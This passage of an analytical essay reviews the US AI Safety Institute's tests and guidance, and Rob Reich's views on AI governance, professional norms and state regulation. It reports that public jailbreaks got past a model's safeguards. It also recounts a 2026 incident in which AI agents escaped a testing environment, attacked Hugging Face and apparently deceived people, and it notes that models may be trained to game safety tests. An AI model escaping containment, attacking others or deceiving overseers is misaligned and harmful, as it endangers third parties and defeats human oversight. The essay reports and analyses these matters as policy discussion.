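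The scores also changed between the two tests in a way that supports Russell's complaint about the field. The December test compared o1 with the same four models the institutes had tested in November, including the upgraded Sonnet. None of the four scored above 36% on the apprentice tasks in November, but one scored 46% in December, on what seems to be the same set of 47 challenges. The best score among them on general reasoning rose from 47% to 58%, while the best on AI development fell from 57% to 49%. NIST did not explain these changes in its summaries. The institutes adjusted the software around the models for the o1 test, which may account for part of the difference, and they may not have run every model on every task. Readers can compare models within one test but can't safely compare scores across the two.

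The clearest findings were about safeguards and biology. Publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, got past the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards in most of the American institute's attempts. On multiple-choice questions about biological research, the model mostly did much worse than human experts, but it sometimes beat them when it had access to specialist software. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, saw "significant shortcomings" in both results in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. NIST was more cautious, pointing out that other models had the same weakness to jailbreaks and that safeguards inside a model are not a company's only protection against misuse. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but NIST did not report whether the company changed anything as a result.

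For the second goal, the institute's main product was guidance on how developers can prevent deliberate misuse of their models. The first draft, in July 2024, had seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), replied that nobody could yet measure some of the risks well, and that the institute should label a practice "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. They praised the institute for being open about these problems, for example by acknowledging that the link between a model's measured ability and the real risk of harm was unclear.

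The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025, after hearing from more than 70 experts. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the draft added appendices on evaluation methods, on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. It also put more weight on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. Safety advocates wanted further changes. The first of five requested in the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) concerned risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company should act. A threshold is of little use until someone can measure whether a model has crossed it, which was a problem both for the advocates, who wanted firmer advice, and for the industry association, which wanted softer advice.

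Comments on the second draft were open until 15 March, so the guidance was unfinished when the administration ended. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

The third goal is the hardest to judge. The consortium had 280 members by July 2024, and the institute had started task forces within it on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards. The institute also tried joint testing with Britain and Singapore in October and November. The three institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B through three well-known sets of test questions, though NIST acknowledged that leading models had probably already mastered at least two of them. The institutes wanted to learn how governments could run a test together and did not expect to discover anything new about the model.

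In eight months the institute had secured access to two companies' models, published two test reports and written two drafts of its main guidance, which is a fair amount for so small an office. But it had hardly begun to fill the scientific gaps it started from, and its successor is still working on them. NIST has since published work on the statistics of AI evaluations and on monitoring models after release, and its draft on measuring how much AI increases what a person can do is open for comment until February 2027. The successor is to concentrate on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", whereas the strategy also covered potential ones, as Russell had wanted.

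### Does safety lead to innovation?

Raimondo claimed that "safety fosters innovation" when she released the strategy. Kelly explained the reasoning when Allen asked her about people who think safety means slowing down. "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation," she said. Allen agreed and added, by analogy, that few people would buy an electric car with a 10% chance of catching fire.

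Neither of them offered evidence, and each step can fail. Unlike a burning car, a chatbot's ability to help someone make a weapon isn't visible to buyers, so a safer model will not necessarily win more trust. People also adopt AI for other reasons. Allen himself described a leading programmer who went from finding AI systems of little use to using them all day within a year, because the systems had become better at writing code. And a test that delays a release slows innovation now, even if it helps later.

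The analogy is weakest for the dangers that most worried the institute. The car's owner is the one who gets burned, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to fix the car. But if a criminal uses a model for a cyberattack, the victims may never have been customers of the company that made it, so the company has much less market incentive to prevent that kind of harm.

Kelly partly addressed this when she said that a serious accident could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation, so companies have their own reasons to get safety right. This long-run claim does not depend on buyers noticing small improvements in safety. When Allen asked why the government was needed if companies already had this incentive, she answered that the stakes were too high, that protecting national security is a core job of government, and that developers needed one agreed standard instead of many competing ones.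 Those are good reasons for having an institute, but they would hold even if safety slowed innovation. The argument that safety helps innovation is plausible for ordinary product failures but remains unsupported for the most severe risks.

It may have been politically useful because it let the institute present itself as helpful to industry. The institute still lost the word "safety" from its name, but the testing continued.

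### "H > AI" and X-Labs

Russell went back to his university, though there appears to be no public record of exactly when. His slogan there was "H > AI", meaning that humans are greater than AI, greater because of it and greater with it. The organizers of *Tethics & Chill: Inside the Guardrails*, an online talk he gave with Reich, said that this idea had guided his work on the strategy. He did not use the phrase in either of his 2023 interviews, so it may be a later name for views he already held. It is also a rather loose guide to policy, because a worker who gets more done with AI may lose the skill needed to check it, and the slogan doesn't indicate whether the extra output or the skill matters more.

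The university has since lent him to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, to run a program called X-Labs. NSF announced the program in May 2026, with up to $1.5 billion in funding over ten years. NSF pays independent teams of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs as they reach agreed milestones, with the aim of turning early ideas into technology that private investors will back.

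Russell told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, an interview published on 1 December, that he wanted to bet on teams rather than projects. Each chosen team first gets about nine months to make some technical progress and work out how to organize itself. According to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*, a team that passes this stage moves on to a longer phase in which its senior people work full time, and it faces another decision before the final phase. NSF had not yet decided who would own the resulting inventions when that article appeared.

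Russell also told Ruiz that what was coming with superintelligence was "anybody's guess". He may have meant only ordinary AI. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the word is now the federal government's term for AI, and that some experts find it more aspirational than accurate. Because the future is unpredictable, Russell advised trying many approaches, as living things do, since optimizing for one goal assumes that you already know what you want. In 2023 he had emphasized standard methods for AI safety. The two views are compatible if funders back a wide range of ideas and then judge them by common tests, but AI safety still has few such tests.

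X-Labs is mostly not about AI safety. Its first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems. In September NSF invited proposals on AI for physical systems and said it would open two more topics before the end of the year, which would complete the list for 2026. The program is smaller than some of its supporters had hoped. rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* had called for 20 labs by 2026, each with $10 million to $50 million a year. NSF's funding averages at most $150 million a year, enough for 15 labs at the bottom of that range or three at the top.

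## What did Rob Reich do at the institute, and what does Reich think AI governance lacks?

Reich agrees with Russell that AI safety lacks a mature science. He also thinks AI research is an immature profession, with few shared rules about responsible conduct and almost no penalty for breaking them. He is a political philosopher at Stanford and is easily confused with the Robert Reich who was President Clinton's labor secretary, because his NIST staff page, *Robert Reich* (2024), also calls him Robert.

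### From philanthropy to computer science

Reich's CV (2026) lists two years of teaching sixth grade in Houston, a 1998 Stanford doctorate in education, and many publications on schools and charity. In 2015 he asked in Boston Review whether effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, had a politics. In *Just Giving* (2018), he argued that philanthropy was failing democracy. From 2013 to 2018 he was on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, emerged. He therefore knew some of the people and funders behind AI safety long before he worked in the field. In his March 2025 talk at FAR.AI, Reich described something of a love-hate relationship with effective altruists, who he thinks talk about humility more than they practice it.

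Reich turned to technology after he saw record numbers of undergraduates leaving the humanities and social sciences for computer science in the early 2010s. He worried that they went on to technology companies without much thought about policy. He began teaching a course on ethics and technology with the computer scientist Mehran Sahami, who taught Stanford's largest class, and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein. In *System Error* (2021), the three argued that technology companies and developers were so fixated on optimization that they often trampled on human values, according to Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview by the university's AI institute. They also described a "race between disruption and democracy", in which innovation runs ahead of the public's ability to set rules.

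### Bringing in civil society

When Reich took the post, he said in Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024) that he would work with civil society organizations, including professional associations, nonprofits, universities and interest groups. Most technical experts on advanced AI work for the companies that build it, so a government that consulted only them would mostly hear from industry. Stanford Impact Labs and Stanford's Haas Center for Public Service ran the program that helped pay for his leave.

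Little of this work is publicly documented. In September 2024, the institute held a listening session with academic and civil society leaders, who wanted a clearer account of its mission, more openness about the aims of the International Network, and attention to a wider range of harms, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). The session fell within Reich's assignment, but his part in it is unclear. In December, the institute's consortium met in person for the first time, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* described the group, which by then had more than 290 members, as a bridge between the government and industry, academia and civil society.

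These meetings show that the institute asked for outside views, but not that it changed anything in response. The request to cover a wider range of harms evidently had little effect on the two test reports the institute published later that year.

Reich's talk is the fullest first-hand account of the institute from anyone covered here, but it contains a few slips. He called Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, the chief technology officer, which was Tabassi's title. He also said he left on 17 January 2025, "the day before the inauguration", but the inauguration was on the 20th. The 17th was a Friday and the last working day before it, which may explain the confusion. A profile on me.sh gives 19 January as the end of his leave.

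### Why law needs a profession

Reich prefers the term "AI governance" to "AI ethics" or "AI policy" because it covers both the laws and regulations that governments make and the standards and sense of responsibility that members of a profession develop themselves. He thinks neither is enough alone, and he hoped to use his position at the institute to help the profession mature faster.

His example is watermarking, or putting a signal in a picture or text to show that AI made it. Congress could easily pass a law requiring watermarks, but legislators don't know how to design a watermark that survives cropping or rewording, and that isn't their job. Reich said nobody can enforce the law if engineers haven't agreed on a method.

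This resembles Tabassi's argument that laws need definitions and tests, but Reich wants engineers to feel responsible for the results as well as supply the specifications. His example goes a little too far, because a law can push an industry to develop a method that doesn't exist yet. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts in car emissions that manufacturers did not know how to make, and new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Reich's claim is most convincing when nobody can say what success would look like, which is often true of AI safety.

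Reich argues that the profession is immature partly because it is young. Universities have taught computer science only since the middle of the twentieth century, and its graduates gained real social power only in the 2000s. In 2022 he compared AI science to a "late-stage teenager" who has discovered great powers but lacks judgment. He gave red-teaming as an example of the result, saying that each company made up its own version and then announced that it had done it.

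In his talk, he also said that fewer than 10% of the 2023 and 2024 papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, came up in a search of abstracts for "safety" or "security". He called this a terrible allocation of talent. There appears to be no published count to check this against, and the method is crude. It would miss a paper on alignment or interpretability that used neither word, and include one that mentioned security in passing. The other papers are not all attempts to make AI more powerful, since the conference also publishes work on fairness, medicine and pure theory. The share of papers is also not a very good measure of a field's maturity, since medical researchers check for side effects in every drug trial, whatever the paper is about.

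Safety has received much more attention since Reich gave the figure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But Cotra described the science of losing control of AI as "nascent" at best. This assessment supports Reich's wider point better than his count of abstracts does.

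### The comparison with gene editing

Reich has used the same contrast since at least 2022. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, dreamed that Hitler was interested in her discovery. She brought together other leading scientists, and they called on the field not to use the tool on human embryos until society had discussed it. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twins as embryos to protect them from HIV. In Reich's telling, conferences and journals then shut him out, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich asks audiences to name an AI developer who suffered professionally for breaking a norm but no law, and in his experience almost nobody can.

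Reich's account simplifies the history. Doudna and her colleagues published their appeal in 2015, about three years after the discovery, but Reich put the gap at less than a year. The scientist did speak at a major conference in Hong Kong, days after the news broke. Reich told his audience that the scientist was imprisoned for separate reasons, but the court convicted him of practicing medicine illegally in the same embryo-editing project.

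More importantly, the norm did not prevent the experiment. The twins had already been born when other scientists in the field turned on him. Expelling someone afterward may deter others, but that helps little if a single violation can do enormous damage.

Biomedical norms also have a lot of law and money behind them. Reich pointed out in 2022 that hospitals have ethics committees, research on people needs approval from a review board, and nobody can try a new drug without permission from regulators. At that time, an AI developer could train and release a model without asking anyone. Reich wanted similar checks for AI, and he cited a Stanford program that made researchers pass an ethics review before they could get certain grants. That works because the researchers need the money. A company with its own money doesn't need such grants, and an engineer there can have an excellent career without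 publishing a paper.

Reich had tried to enforce a norm himself. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a hateful section of the message board 4chan, then let it post there more than 30,000 times without revealing that it was a bot. Reich and the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang led a public statement that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure", according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. By 5 July, 360 people had signed, including researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. Hugging Face, the platform where Kilcher had shared the model, restricted access to it, and its chief executive called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", according to Fortune (2022). Kilcher replied that nobody had shown him a concrete example of harm.

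The episode shows that AI researchers could agree on a norm, at least in an extreme case. But the most tangible penalty came from a company that controlled access to the model, and it affected the model more than its maker.

A closer parallel to Doudna's appeal came on 28 July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to slow down automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). The employees did not promise to stop any work themselves, as the gene-editing scientists had asked their colleagues to do.

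Reich suggests changing the bodies that give researchers their reputations, for example by getting people who care about safety elected to the NeurIPS board. He thinks it would be a mistake for the government to tell such bodies what to do. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, goes further and proposes that engineers should need a license to build commercial AI products. That would give engineers a strong reason to refuse dangerous orders, and losing a license would hurt far more than losing a place at a conference. But a licensing body has to know what competent practice is, and Reich complains that the field doesn't know yet.

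### Testing models without certifying them

Reich thought it had been easy to get companies to accept government tests, although he had no direct knowledge of the White House's negotiations with them in 2023. People inside the companies knew how quickly their models were improving and how others might misuse them. A company whose model the government had tested could say it hadn't relied only on its own tests, and it would have some protection against liability if there were a disaster.

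A company benefits most if people take a test as proof that its model is safe, but the institute's tests were too narrow to prove that, so its staff kept repeating that they were not a certification agency. That was the right choice given how uncertain the tests were. It also made the tests less useful to companies as protection, which weakens Reich's argument that companies would always want them.

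Self-interest is a fairly fragile basis for testing because it holds only as long as the tests place little burden on companies and don't find anything that would delay a release. When Reich observed that no company had withdrawn, the institute had published only two pre-release tests and had no power to delay either model's release.

### How existential risk became national security

An online listener asked Reich whether it was wise to present AI safety as a matter of national security. He replied that around 2014 to 2016, people close to effective altruism talked about "existential risk", meaning the possible extinction of humanity. Reich didn't think this was politically savvy. By his account, they later spoke of "catastrophic risk" instead, and someone showed security officials a demonstration of how AI might help make a biological weapon. Officials who would have ignored a thought experiment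 about extinction paid attention to the demonstration, and policy continued in that direction.

Reich said he was describing what he thought had happened and wasn't endorsing it. He couldn't name anyone who had planned the change, so his account is an informed guess. Officials may have worried about weapons and cyberattacks without much prompting, since security agencies usually worry about those threats.

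In 2024, Reich had expected the institute to help find out whether models amplify bias and discrimination, as well as whether they could help someone design a weapon. Under the narrower focus, the published tests did not cover bias or discrimination. The listener also worried about privacy, which can easily be neglected when security comes first.

It also had a clear political benefit. In March 2025, Reich expected the work to continue because the Trump administration had just as much reason to fear biological weapons and cyberattacks as the Biden administration had. He worried most that mass dismissals of recently hired federal employees would accidentally gut the institute. He considered the British institute's change of name from "safety" to "security" little more than rebranding.

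He was largely right about the testing, which continued under two new names. He was too hopeful that the institute and the International Network would go on in much the same form. By June the administration had told the institute's successor to resist foreign regulation of American technology. The work closest to national security survived best.

### Should China have been included?

Reich's preference for nonpartisan scientific bodies points toward including China in the network. One of his models was the Federal Reserve, which answers to elected politicians but tries to base its policy on expertise.

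The case for including China rests on shared risks and shared professional standards, and the gene-editing story gives it some support. The scientist had done postdoctoral work at Stanford and was active in international research, so he lost something when he was shut out. The story also shows the limits of inclusion, since that contact did not stop him.

The case against is partly about values, because a network based on human rights would lose its meaning if it ignored them. It is also about power, because American officials, Reich said, wanted to preserve their country's lead for its military and political importance. A good test for dangerous abilities can reveal how to bring them out, and a government might not want to share that knowledge with a rival.

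These arguments apply more to some of the network's possible activities than to others. Governments could share general methods, such as how to report uncertainty, while sharing the details of weapons tests only with allies. They could also rely on unofficial meetings between experts, which Reich said had included Chinese participants. AI Frontiers has since suggested that the United States and China could each give auditors broad access to their major AI companies, which would require far more trust than a shared testing manual.

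### Waiting for a catastrophe

Reich called it "a feature, not a bug" of democracy that law lags behind technology, because legislators who act before a technology has matured and spread may write the wrong rules. Policy then changes in one of two ways. It can move in small steps, like the EU's AI Act and the founding of the safety institutes, which he saw as the start of a policy window that might last a decade. Or a catastrophe can force politicians to act, as when the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the Patriot Act.

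"So it's perverse to wish for a catastrophe, but nevertheless, we await one," Reich said. He wanted people to prepare dramatic policies in advance for several kinds of disaster and thought too few were doing so.

Waiting is a poor plan if the first disaster is too severe to recover from, and some of the dangers the institute was testing for might be that bad. Waiting also gives companies time to become too powerful to regulate. Reich said in 2024 that many people thought governments had missed their chance to contain the problems of social media in the 2010s, and that they didn't want to repeat the mistake.

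His earlier interview suggests how he would reply. He said in 2022 that scandals often provoke reform but that it "needn't be a reactive process". He argued that professional norms mattered even more because AI was so far ahead of the law. This position is consistent, but it relies most on those norms, which he considers the weakest part of the system. If AI researchers lack strong norms, the public has little protection while the law catches up.

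### The Hugging Face attack and California

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. When Reich joined the institute, he had given a milder example of an agent: a program that plans a dinner party and orders the ingredients. After the attack, he said that "we're no longer in the realm of the hypothetical" (Pinney, 2026, *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group*). In a September discussion, Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, he said that the agents' apparently deliberate deception troubled him most, more than their ability to work together. Deception is a particular problem for his approach because people learn little from a test if the model can hide what it would do elsewhere.

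Politicians responded to the attack in much the way Reich had described, although it was not the catastrophe he had been expecting. According to DW, members of Congress proposed a power to shut down dangerous AI, and a separate bipartisan group proposed independent security audits. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. He revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch" for advanced models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). As Reich had advised, the idea of a kill switch was available when politicians wanted one. Whether it would work is unclear, and one of Newsom's own advisers listed reliable shutdown among the hardest questions in the field.

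Reich is another of those four advisers. The proposals before them include placing independent outsiders inside AI companies to check their safety claims, according to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). This would go well beyond what US AISI could do with voluntary access. Reich defended state action by calling the states "laboratories of democracy", which can try different policies before the country adopts one. He told Pinney that building a testing environment no agent could escape from would be only a "band-aid". He would rather speed up the science of measurement and give policymakers better tools for understanding AI.

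Companies and governments are already relying on that science. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body in September to test advanced models before release. Such a body could meet Reich's old objection that one company's code of conduct does little good unless the others follow it, but it would also leave the industry with a large say in judging itself. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes outside evaluators as a new class of professionals who audit AI systems for the companies that make them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, raises doubts about their independence and methods.

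Better access and stricter independence would help with the first of those doubts, but the second is harder to resolve. Cotra points out that there is still no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. An independent auditor working inside a company would have the same problem.
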